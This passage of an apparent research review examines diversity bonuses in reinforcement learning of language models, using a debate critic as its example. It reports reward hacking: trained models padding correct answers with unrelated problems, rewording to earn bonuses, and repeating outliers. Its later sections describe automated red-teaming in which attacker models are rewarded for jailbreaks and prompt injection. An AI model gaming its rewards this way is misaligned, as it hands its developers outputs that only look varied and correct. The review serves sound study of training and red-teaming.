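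Lee and colleagues checked cosine distance and bigram distance against the labels. Bigram distance is the word-overlap measure from the earlier drug example, applied to pairs of neighbouring words. Both measures made errors in each direction. In one case, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method in similar notation. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions farther apart than the pair with different methods.

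One cause is that all solutions to a problem share some material, because solvers restate the conditions, take the same first steps and format the answer the same way. To measure this overlap, Lee and colleagues took each word in a solution, found what share of the correct solutions to that problem contained it, and averaged the results. The median across problems was 61.2%. On problems with more overlap than the median, both distances were much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs. The same difficulty arises with critiques of a single claim, since nearly all of them will mention the drug, the deaths and the 30%.

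The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers wrote three light and three heavy paraphrases of each solution. The light ones changed only local wording or notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. The heavy ones also changed the presentation, such as from terse to wordy. Light paraphrasing alone pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches, and heavy paraphrasing added little.

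This comparison is somewhat lopsided because the different-approach pairs kept their original wording. Paraphrasing them too might have moved them farther apart, so the test does not show that the distances contain no information about approach. But this is still the relevant comparison for a bonus, because a critic can either reword its familiar objection or state a new one in its usual style. The test suggests that rewording may earn a larger bonus.

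### Ranking sets of solutions

Eighty pairs are too few to test many measures, so Lee and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, as a judge to group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. In early trials with a simple prompt, the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or an extra checking step. In the final prompt, they listed such differences as irrelevant and instructed the judge to merge groups when in doubt and to recheck every pair of groups at the end.

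The judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It made only two errors on the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, which implies that it matched the researchers' ruling on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85%, with seven errors on the clear pairs and five on the disputed ones. Either judge seems good enough to sort clear cases in bulk, but these results don't settle what should count as different in a borderline case.

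Lee and colleagues used this judge to run a ranking test on problems that allow at least three approaches. In each trial, they compared two sets of four solutions, one covering one more approach than the other, and checked whether a measure scored the set with more approaches higher. Guessing would succeed half the time. The sets covered one and two approaches in the first tier, two and three in the second, and three and four in the third.

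The researchers tested five measures: distinct equations, Self-BLEU, bigram distance, cosine distance and the newer reasoning path divergence. The last uses a language model to break each solution into steps, then compares the steps' embeddings. All five did well in the first tier and much worse in the second and third. The pattern held for solutions from three models, with four other embedding models and on harder olympiad problems. In a separate test on single pairs, cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for every model, and reasoning path divergence did no better than counting word pairs.

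Part of the drop between tiers comes from averaging. Suppose a perfect measure gives a distance of 1 to solutions with different approaches and 0 to solutions with the same approach. Four solutions form six pairs. If the solutions cover one, two, three or four approaches as evenly as possible, the average distance is 0, 0.67, 0.83 or 1. Going from one approach to two adds 0.67, but each later approach adds only 0.17, and differences in wording can easily hide a change that small. The later tiers are therefore harder even for a measure that compares two solutions equally well in every tier. A bonus based on average distance has the same weakness, and would reward a critic four times as much for its second refutation as for its third.

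The measures work best when a critic has one refutation and needs a second, as the drug critic does. But the ranking test used solutions from models that were not rewarded for variety, so its results may not hold for a critic in training, which can earn a bonus by rewording. Approach coverage still fell when Lee and colleagues trained models with diversity bonuses.

A claim may also have only one refutation. The researchers' filter for problems with several workable approaches passed only 33% of one standard training set and 0.7% of an easier set of school problems. If a claim has only one defect, any variety among its sound refutations is cosmetic, and a high diversity score is a warning sign.

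In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) measured the embedding distance between each model's correct solutions. Because distance can also reflect paraphrasing, they had GPT-5.1 rate the variety of mathematical strategy in the same models' solutions from 0 to 3. On all four problem sets with both scores, the scores agreed on which of two trained models was more varied. But the two scores ranked the problem sets differently. For the model with standard training, Minerva had the largest average distance (0.0216) and the lowest strategy rating (0.59), while AIME24 had about half that distance (0.0110) and the highest rating (1.00). The sets pose different kinds of problem, and the AIME24 ratings cover only nine problems. Still, a larger distance on one task evidently doesn't always mean more strategies than a smaller distance on another.

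### What a loosely instructed judge rewards

A language-model judge can also give credit for wording if its instructions allow it. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) introduced DQO, a training method that rewards a group of responses for having embeddings that point in different directions. To check the results, they gave GPT-4o-mini the responses of two models and asked it to score the diversity of each model's responses from 0 to 1, but the prompt did not define diversity.

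GPT-4o-mini preferred the DQO model on school mathematics problems, by 0.5 to 0.2. Its explanation mentioned different strategies, but the examples it quoted were stock phrases, such as "Step X: Determine the..." and "Let's denote the total number...". On a general instruction-following task it gave the DQO model 0.8 against 0.4, and praised its lists, formatting and humorous tone. With short stories it focused more on content, noting the variety of characters and professions, though it also noted when stories began alike. Such a judge could easily reward the drug critic for making the same self-selection objection twice, once in a bulleted list and once as a joke.

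Chen and colleagues defend the ratings with a small human study. For 18 prompts, people read four responses from each model and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they thought the DQO model was more diverse. People and GPT-4o-mini both favoured DQO on 16 of the 18. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of scores highly correlated, but their published numbers give a correlation of only about 0.41. GPT-4o-mini thus matched people on which model was more varied, but was a weak guide to how much more. The study also cannot settle whether the variety was cosmetic, because it did not ask people to judge ideas separately from form.

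Human ratings of diversity may also be influenced by quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for quality and diversity. One training method did worse on diversity with these readers than with the automatic measure, possibly because people hesitate to call a set of poor stories diverse. If so, human raters might give a critic's weak but new objection less credit than a polished repetition.

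### From solutions to objections

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics, where the line between a method and its presentation is relatively clear. Objections are probably harder to sort. In *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), Reimers, Schiller and colleagues asked six experts to rate the similarity of 50 pairs of arguments on controversial topics. The experts' agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The mathematics annotators agreed 80% of the time, which is roughly 0.6 after a similar adjustment for chance. The comparison is loose because the experts had more labels to choose from, and the same adjustment gives only about 0.34 for geometry.

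The experts also made a coarser judgment than sorting refutations requires. They looked for arguments about the same aspect of a topic, such as equal access to the internet, whereas two refutations belong to the same class only if they identify the same defect for the same reason. "The patients chose their own treatment" and "the treated patients were younger" both concern how comparable the groups were, but adjusting for age would answer the second and might not answer the first. Their wording and topic don't show whether they are one refutation or two, because that depends on which reply would defeat them.

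Another advantage of the mathematics studies is that Lee and colleagues compared only solutions that reached the right answer, so every approach they counted worked. But in a debate, all of these measures could record an objection based on a made-up quotation as a new idea, even though it refutes nothing.

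## What happened when models were trained on diversity rewards

A model rewarded for scoring high on a diversity measure may find ways to raise its score that tests on existing texts didn't cover. Researchers have trained language models on several of these measures, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and a judge can sort correct solutions by approach.

### A determinant instead of an average

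A known weakness of average distance as a reward is that a group of answers can score well by forming two tight clusters far apart, because many pairs then have one answer in each cluster. Chen and colleagues' training method, DQO, replaces the average with a determinant.

For each prompt, DQO samples k answers and turns each into an embedding vector of length 1. It then fills a k × k matrix L with the cosine similarities between them. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. For two answers with similarity c, it is 1 − c². If one vector is a combination of the others, the box is flat and the determinant is zero. In its basic form, the objective is

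Σ r(yᵢ) + α ln det(L) − β KL

where r(yᵢ) is the quality reward for answer i, α sets the weight of diversity, and the last term is the KL penalty described earlier. The logarithm of a determinant near zero is a huge negative number, which made training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore use det(L + I), where I is the identity matrix.

These original calculations compare the scores for four answers:

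| Four answers | Average cosine distance | det(L) | ln det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Two pairs of copies, pointing in opposite directions | 1.33 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Two pairs of copies, at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Four answers, all at right angles | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Four answers in two opposite clusters have the highest average distance possible for four vectors, but DQO scores them no higher than four copies of one answer.

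Chen and colleagues tested this by training a model to recommend a city to visit, with a reason, and then sampling 100 recommendations. With a quality reward alone, the model chose Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With average distance as the diversity reward, it chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times and named only two other cities. With the determinant, it named 11 cities, but 86 of the recommendations were for Budapest, Chiang Mai or New Orleans. Taking the city as the class C, the entropy H(C) was 0.13 nats with the quality reward alone, 1.11 with average distance and 1.52 with the determinant.

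The determinant worked well here partly because a different city is a different answer. With critiques, a model can also break up a tight cluster by rewording them. Suppose any two differently worded critiques of the drug claim have a similarity of 0.8, whether or not they make the same objection. Four rewordings of the self-selection objection would then score 2.03, while two different refutations, each stated twice word for word, would score 1.86.

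### Correct answers with unrelated problems attached

Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At first the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model learned to solve each problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

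The researchers tried multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that only relevant text would count. The model then produced filler that looked relevant. For example, after calculating how many hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it added an unrequested problem about how long Bobby walked his dog and solved that too.

The padding stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model, a separate network that scored the quality of the whole response. They don't report how often the padding occurred, but the padded answers in their examples were correct, so limiting a bonus to correct answers would not have prevented it.

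*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns of the same problem and combines several defences against it. A response gets diversity credit only if its quality passes a threshold set for that prompt, and it loses reward for excessive length, the wrong language or faulty formatting. Its diversity score is its distance to the nearest other response, so one outlier can't raise the scores of a group of near-copies.

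A debate judge reads the whole critique, but in the setup that Kenton and colleagues used, it votes only on whether the proposer's answer is right, so it doesn't offer the same protection as the reward model. A drug critic that exposes the arithmetic error in its first sentence could win every vote and then fill the rest of its critique with varied remarks about the history of clinical trials. To discourage this, the judge would have to mark down irrelevant text even in a winning critique.

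### Varied wording with better and worse results

Chen and colleagues then compared DQO with three other methods on GSM8K. Plain GRPO, the standard algorithm, has no diversity bonus. GRPO-likelihood gives correct answers extra reward when the model assigns them low probability, and GRPO-entropy adds an entropy bonus for correct answers. The researchers measured pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers is correct.

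| Method | Distinct-4 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| GRPO-likelihood | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| GRPO-entropy | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.42 | 91.2% |

GRPO-likelihood produced by far the most varied wording and the worst results. DQO's wording was only a little more varied than plain GRPO's, but its pass@10 was 3.3 points higher. The entropy bonus, which earlier sections treated sceptically, did better still. Chen and colleagues took the settings for the two rival methods from the original papers, so better tuning might have helped GRPO-likelihood. It performed about as well as DQO on a general instruction-following task.

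Varied wording did not always come with worse answers. When Chen and colleagues raised DQO's diversity weight α from 0.5 to 5, distinct-4 rose from 0.33 to 0.62 and pass@10 from 89.2% to 93.3%. In another run, they set α to 2 and strengthened the diversity term by giving the identity matrix a tenth of its usual weight. The resulting model's distinct-4 was 0.88, only slightly above GRPO-likelihood's, but its pass@10 was 91.3%, 11 points higher. However, its pass@1, the chance of a correct answer on a single attempt, was 63.5%, compared with 76.8% for plain GRPO.

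New approaches probably explain little of the gain, because almost no GSM8K problems passed the filter that Lee and colleagues used to find problems with several workable approaches. The gain more likely comes from varied attempts repeating the same slip less often.

### DIVER pays only correct solutions

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, built a bonus with more safeguards. Their method, DIVER, gives a correct solution the reward

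1 + λ min(d, σ)

and a wrong one 0. Here d measures how much the solution differs from the other rollouts for the same problem, σ caps the bonus, and λ shrinks during training. In the textual version, d is the average of 1 − BLEU against each other rollout. In the equation version, it is the share of the solution's equations that appear in no other rollout.

The restriction to correct solutions was essential. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus for every solution, or only for wrong ones, responses became extremely long and test scores fell sharply. A length penalty stopped responses from growing longer, but accuracy stayed poor.

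They also offer a proof that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but the proof fails for DIVER. It relies on potential-based shaping, which rewards each step for the change in some quantity. The guarantee holds if that quantity always ends at the same value, because the extra rewards then add up to the same total for every solution. In DIVER, the quantity ends at the diversity of the finished solution. Two correct solutions that used to earn the same reward can now earn different amounts, so the bonus changes which solutions are optimal.

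The results were still good. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DIVER averaged 42.3 on six mathematics benchmarks in its textual version and 43.0 in its equation version, against 40.7 for a variant of GRPO that also encourages exploration. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, DIVER's pass@32 was 50.0%, compared with 43.3% for a rival method that keeps entropy from collapsing, a difference of only two problems. On the much larger OlympiadBench, DIVER beat the GRPO variant by 2.1 points, or about 14 problems.

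Hu and colleagues argue that the improvement is more than superficial, because a language-model judge ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of cases. But they asked the judge about completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. A model that always used the same method and wrote it up well could rank first on all four.

### Fewer approaches after training

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether these rewards preserve a variety of approaches. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) for 100 steps on competition-style problems, using plain GRPO, DQO and both versions of DIVER. They then sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems and had GPT-5.2 group the correct ones by approach.

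Their measure, approach coverage or Cov@16, is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. If a model has M correct solutions to a problem and nᵢ of them use approach i, the estimate is

Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An approach that appears once in 64 correct solutions adds 0.25, because a random 16 of them would include it a quarter of the time. Coverage therefore depends on how often a model uses each approach as well as on how many it knows.

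| | 3B, main run | 3B, average of three runs | 3B main run, second judge | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Plain GRPO | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual | 1.52 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.57 |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than it had before training. In the main 3B run, DQO and the equation version of DIVER kept slightly more coverage than plain GRPO, but neither advantage is reliable. Over three training runs, DQO fell just below plain GRPO, and the equation version's lead of 0.05 was less than half of the run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.12. The second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, ranked every diversity method below plain GRPO.

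The second judge also weakens the evidence against the textual version. In the main 3B run, the textual version's coverage was 0.27 below plain GRPO's when judged by GPT-5.2, but only 0.04 below when judged by Claude Sonnet 5. So at 3B, the bonuses did not prevent the loss of coverage that ordinary reinforcement learning also causes, but there is little sign that they made it worse.

The 7B results look worse for the bonuses. All three variants were between 0.19 and 0.25 below plain GRPO. These gaps are larger than most of the variation between the 3B runs, but Lee and colleagues trained each 7B model only once.

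Longer training reduced coverage further. After 200 steps, the 3B models' coverage was 1.45 with both plain GRPO and textual DIVER, and 1.59 with DQO. The DQO model's single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench was also 5.5 points below the plain GRPO model's, so it may have kept more approaches only because training had changed it less.

### Where the extra textual diversity came from

DIVER kept its target measures high even as approach coverage fell. To explain this, Lee and colleagues broke the textual diversity score into parts. Let a be the share of solution pairs that use the same approach, s the average textual distance within those pairs, and t the average distance within pairs that use different approaches. The score is then

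a × s + (1 − a) × t

Measured diversity can rise because responses that use the same approach become less alike, because responses that use different approaches become less alike, or because the mix of same-approach and different-approach pairs changes. Between steps 25 and 100, the first of these accounted for 80.6% of the increase, so the model was mostly writing up the same methods in more varied ways.

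The formula behind that percentage weights each kind of pair by how common it is. If 80% of pairs shared an approach and every pair moved apart by the same amount, same-approach pairs would account for 80% of the increase. The figure therefore doesn't show that the bonus favoured rewording within an approach. The remaining 19.4% didn't necessarily come from new approaches either, since rewording can also push different-approach pairs apart.

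Lee and colleagues' test of the equation version avoids this weighting problem. They compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach to sets of four split evenly between two approaches. During training, the variety of equations rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly steady in the two-approach sets. We would expect this pattern from a model that learns to write the same algebra in different ways.

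### Why pass@k can rise without new approaches

In the three 3B runs, Textual DIVER had the lowest average approach coverage of any method but the highest average pass@32 on OlympiadBench, at 66.5% against 65.1% for plain GRPO.

In another experiment that helps explain this, Lee and colleagues gave a 3B model written plans for different approaches to each problem and had it attempt the problem several times under each plan. They then grouped the solutions into sets that varied in size and in the number of approaches they included. The table shows how often a set contained at least one correct answer.

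| Solutions in the set | One approach | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| 16 | 81.7% | 86.2% |

Using four approaches instead of one added between four and five points to pass@k. Making 16 attempts instead of four, with a single approach, added 14.5 points. Much of pass@k therefore comes from retrying a method that the model sometimes gets wrong. A diversity bonus can raise pass@k by making those attempts less alike, which helps someone who wants a correct answer.

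The benefit for a critic is smaller. One good reply from the proposer can defeat the self-selection objection in every wording, in which case 16 attempts at it are no better than one. More attempts help only when the objection is sound and the critic sometimes states it badly. If the critic's pass@k rose, it would be winning at least once against more claims, but possibly with the same few objections as before.

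### A steadier novelty bonus

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, studied variety in the kinds of steps a model takes while reasoning, such as guessing and backtracking, rather than in its wording or approach. They trained a 7B model on grid puzzles, tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems, and used a classifier to label each passage of a solution by its role. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut tentative guesses from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The model had become better at carrying out a plan but less likely to drop one that wasn't working.

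Their remedy was a novelty bonus for correct solutions. The bonus depends on how surprising a solution is to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, compared with other correct solutions to the same puzzle. They averaged surprise over only the 100 most surprising tokens because most of a 25,000-token solution is predictable. The bonus can raise or lower a solution's reward by at most 0.2.

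Before the full training run, Maniparambil and colleagues compared several bonuses in a smaller pilot with two types of puzzle and shorter responses. The novelty bonus and an entropy bonus tied, each reaching a pass@32 of 28% at its best step. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, whereas the novelty run remained stable through step 20. Two other entropy-based methods reached only 17% and 14%. Maniparambil and colleagues call the pilot a screening study and did not repeat the comparison at full scale. The entropy run's decline fits the instability that Shen and Cao and colleagues saw with entropy bonuses.

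At full scale, pass@32 was 36% with the novelty bonus and 29% without it. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other model missed, but missed 9 that the other solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time (this report's calculation), so the gain is promising but uncertain.

The bonus restored backtracking to 0.41 instances per solution and raised guesses to 1.2. On the 16 newly solved problems, a sequence of guessing and backtracking appeared in 3 of the 24 successful attempts and 8 of the 488 failures. The sequence was much more common among the successes, but 21 of them did not contain it.

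For the drug critic, this could be the most useful kind of variety, because a critic that drops a weak objection partway through might then find the division. However, Maniparambil and colleagues did not count approaches or test whether the model could earn the bonus with odd wording. A hundred unusual words would also surprise the frozen model. The bonus would be easier to exploit in a 200-token critique, where the 100 most surprising tokens make up half the text.

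### From small solvers to debaters

All these models are small by current standards, with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters. A larger model may know more approaches, but it may also be better at finding ways to earn a bonus without taking a new approach. Lee and colleagues tested two sizes, and their results don't show which effect matters more. Before training, the 7B model covered fewer approaches than the 3B model on the same problems.

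Their choice of problems also limits the results. They estimated coverage only on problems for which every 3B model produced at least 16 correct solutions. A small model can already solve these problems, whereas a critic most needs a new argument when its usual one fails. Harder problems also tend to allow more approaches. The filter for several workable approaches passed 49% of OlympiadBench, compared with 33% of the problems from the training set. A bonus might help more on harder problems, but this experiment could not detect that.

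Evidence from outside mathematics points in a similar direction. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, one version of a story-writing model was rewarded for both quality and the cosine distance between its stories. The average distance rose from 0.17 to 0.23. Evenness scores, where 1 is a perfectly even mix, rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for genre but fell from 0.53 to 0.36 for tone and from 0.55 to 0.24 for style. There was no comparison run with the quality reward alone, so that reward may have caused some of the decline. In a separate comparison, human readers gave DQO's stories 2.8 out of 5 for diversity, the lowest of three methods. But DQO had barely increased the distance between stories there, so the low rating is weak evidence of what a stronger reward would do.

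The padding result seems the most likely to carry over to debate, because it depends on a difference between what the grader checks and what the bonus measures, and that difference is not specific to mathematics. The coverage figures are harder to apply to debate, because Lee and colleagues counted only correct solutions, whereas a debate judge may also reward false objections.

Debate also has an opponent, which these experiments lacked. Unlike a mathematics problem, a proposer can learn to answer a familiar objection. Once it does, every wording of that objection starts to lose, and a bonus given only to winning critiques stops rewarding new wordings. The critic then has an incentive to change its argument. But if it has never pointed out the arithmetic error, training has no such critique to reinforce, and the proposer may go on winning with the 30% figure.

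## What automated red-teaming reports show

Automated red-teaming supplies some of the missing evidence, because the model in training does face an opponent. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system fail, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. In the automated version, one language model (the attacker) writes messages to another (the target). A grader, usually a classifier or a third model, checks whether the target's response breaks a rule, and reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for each failure it causes.

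The attacker looks for flaws in a target much as a debate critic looks for flaws in a claim, and each can earn the full reward with a single reliable success. Developers want to know about many different failures, but rewarding only success gives the attacker no reason to look for a second one.

### How success narrows the search

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained three attackers on success alone while their targets learned to resist them. Each attacker wrote eight messages for each of 26 test goals, and Tava measured the average cosine distance between messages with the same goal. After 24 updates, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39%, and the share of goals on which the first message succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

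Part of the fall occurred because the messages grew longer, and longer messages tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared messages of similar length, the fall shrank to between 28% and 32%. But the attackers' approach seems to have narrowed too. Hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for 14% of early successes and 63% of late ones, according to automated labels.

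A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared an attacker facing a fixed target with one facing a target that kept learning. After 12 updates, the first retained 50% of its original spread and the second retained 89%. The learning target slowed the narrowing, as might be expected when old attacks stop working, but learning targets evidently don't prevent it, because the three attackers in the earlier study narrowed despite facing them. Messages that resembled previous successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled previous failures, so the attacker kept earning more reward by returning to them.

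Tava ran each condition only once. The targets also learned slowly, taking about 12 optimisation steps per round, while the attacker could take up to 128. A proposer that learns as fast as its critic might keep the critic's arguments varied for longer.

### The curiosity reward

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added both kinds of exploration bonus to the attacker's reward:

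R(y) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ ln π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

Here x is the attacker's message, y is the target's reply, and R(y) is the grader's score. The β term is the KL penalty described earlier, and the λ term is an entropy bonus. B₁ and B₂ are novelty bonuses:

B₁(x) = −Σ SelfBLEU(x, n)

B₂(x) = −Σ cos(E(x), E(x′))

The sum in B₁ runs over several lengths n of word sequence, and the sum in B₂ runs over every message x′ that the attacker has written since training began. Self-BLEU uses the same history as its reference texts. Novelty bonuses use this history because an entropy bonus does not account for past messages, so an attacker could satisfy it indefinitely by choosing at random among the same few successes. A novelty bonus should make a message less rewarding as the attacker repeats it.

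Hong and colleagues tested each term separately. The entropy bonus slightly increased embedding distance but had no effect on word overlap. Rewarding low word overlap improved both measures, and all three terms together produced the most diversity. On two instruction-following targets, the full reward also made the attacker more successful, which suggests it helped exploration. However, the researchers measured diversity by word overlap and embedding distance, which they had also rewarded, so an attacker that had only learned to reword its messages could also have scored well.

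### Repeating an outlier

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) traced another weakness of the embedding bonus to the growing history of messages. As the history gets longer, each new message has less effect on the average similarity, so an attacker can find one unusual message and keep repeating it.

A short derivation shows how this happens. If every embedding has length 1 and m is the average of the embeddings in the history, then the average similarity between a new message with embedding v and the history is v · m. (Hong and colleagues use a sum instead of an average, which ranks messages in the same order.) The history therefore affects the bonus only through m, and the message whose embedding points furthest away from m gets the largest bonus. Adding another copy of that message to a history of n messages shifts m by an amount proportional to 1/(n + 1).

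As an invented example, suppose the drug critic has written 10,000 critiques in its usual style, with an average similarity of 0.7 to one another. It then writes one as a limerick, which has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. The critic could repeat the limerick 6,250 times before a critique in its usual style earned an equal bonus. The word-overlap bonus would discourage exact copies, but the critic could earn both bonuses by rewording the limerick each time.

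Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to compare each message only with its k nearest neighbours, the k past messages most similar to it:

B(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(E(x), E(x′))

The bonus for each output depends on its k nearest neighbours, with k set to 16. After 16 copies of a limerick, its nearest neighbours are all copies of itself, so its bonus is as low as possible.

Zhao and colleagues tested the remedy by running their method with 16 neighbours and with the whole history. The whole history gave a higher average distance (0.411 against 0.391) but lower scores on three other diversity measures. Repeated outliers could produce this pattern, since a few distant clusters are enough to raise an average. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation among the three runs. When the researchers added the remedy to the curiosity reward, all four measures improved and the success rate rose slightly.

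Comparing nearest neighbours solves repetition but not rewording. If the embedding model is highly sensitive to style, the drug critic could still earn a larger bonus for a sonnet about self-selection than for a plain sentence about the arithmetic error.

### Length, multiplied rewards and style

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI gave the attacker a wide range of goals and several attempts at each. They found that it could easily raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, much as Chen and colleagues' models padded correct answers with unrelated problems, so they penalized length.

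They also multiplied the parts of the reward together:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_example measures how similar the first attempt is to an example written for the assigned goal. From the second attempt on, R_diversity replaces it and equals one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, before some rescaling. Suppose one attacker scores 1 for success and 0 for diversity, and another scores 0.5 and 0.4. The first attacker, which never varies, gets the higher reward if the scores are added (1 versus 0.9), but the second does if they are multiplied (0.2 versus 0). Beutel and colleagues found that multiplication worked best at keeping the attacker from neglecting any part of the reward.

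Finally, they removed goal content from the embeddings. Since the goals already varied, they wanted the diversity reward to reflect the style and tactics of the attack. They took the part of each embedding that some combination of the goals' embeddings could reproduce, and subtracted it:

E_style(x) = E(x) − P E(x)

where P projects a vector onto the space that the goal embeddings span.

Measurements in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) support this step. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, two messages with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. The average fell to 0.65 when only the strategy differed and to 0.35 when only the goal differed. Without the subtraction, embedding distance therefore mostly measures topic.

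The same subtraction would only partly help in debate. All critiques of the drug claim share a topic, so removing the claim's content might make their differences easier to see. But the remaining vector would still mix the defect with the critique's style. Beutel and colleagues could leave style in their score because they wanted to vary it.

They compared their full method with plain reinforcement learning and with the curiosity reward on attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe content. They measured diversity as average cosine distance, and style diversity as the same distance after the subtraction.

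| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Full method | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The curiosity reward quadrupled both diversity scores compared with plain reinforcement learning. Yet when Beutel and colleagues read examples of the attacks, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". This was an informal impression, not a study with independent readers, but it suggests that attacks can still look alike after a fourfold increase in these scores. The curiosity attacker's success rate also varied enormously among its three runs.

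The full method scored better on every measure, but its attacker largely ignored the assigned goals. It succeeded only 3% of the time according to a grader that checked for the specific goal. The way Beutel and colleagues combined the rewards may explain this. For this task, they calculated R_success by averaging the goal grader's score with a general moderation model's score instead of multiplying the two, so the attacker could ignore the goal and still earn half of that reward.

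### The same failure in newer attackers

More recently, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether diversity rewards produce new strategies. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, they trained attackers to carry out prompt injection, or hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They tried several diversity rewards and scored the results on different measures of similarity. Lower scores in the three middle columns mean more diversity.

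| Diversity reward | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to GPT-4o-mini | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Every attacker in Wen and colleagues' study did well on the diversity measure it was rewarded for, with almost no loss of attack success, but did not always improve on the others. Rewarding low BLEU nearly eliminated word overlap, but embedding similarity rose. Rewarding GPT-4o-mini's judgement of diversity left embedding similarity unchanged.

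When Wen and colleagues read the messages, they often found the same strategy in all of them. The attacker with the BLEU reward changed capital letters and wording. The attacker with the embedding reward put a random, irrelevant question in front of the same message, a text version of the noisy television. GPT-4o-mini gave this attacker's messages a similarity of only 0.01, so using a language model to judge diversity did not detect this. Wen and colleagues don't report how many messages they read or how often each trick appeared, but their examples show that both kinds of measure can reward cosmetic changes.

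*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* likewise warned in 2025 that diverse embeddings need not bring diverse attack styles or kinds of harm.

Diversity rewards sometimes help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that in one setting, such a reward slightly reduced success on familiar tasks but increased it on unfamiliar ones, and made the successful attacks more varied. But adding the reward to the settings that had worked best without it made training collapse.

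Song and colleagues gave diversity rewards only to attacks that passed an effectiveness threshold. In a test on 30 goals, lowering the threshold to zero raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut success on the first attempt from 67% to 41%. However, the threshold would not have stopped the tricks that Wen and colleagues found, because those attacks succeeded.

### What the opponent learns

Developers also train the target on successful attacks, so repetitive attacks can leave it with undiscovered weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a more successful attacker provides better training material. It compares Wen and colleagues' method with PISmith, an attacker whose entropy bonus shrinks once its attacks often succeed. Against one small model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 tasks, compared with 33% for Wen and colleagues' method.

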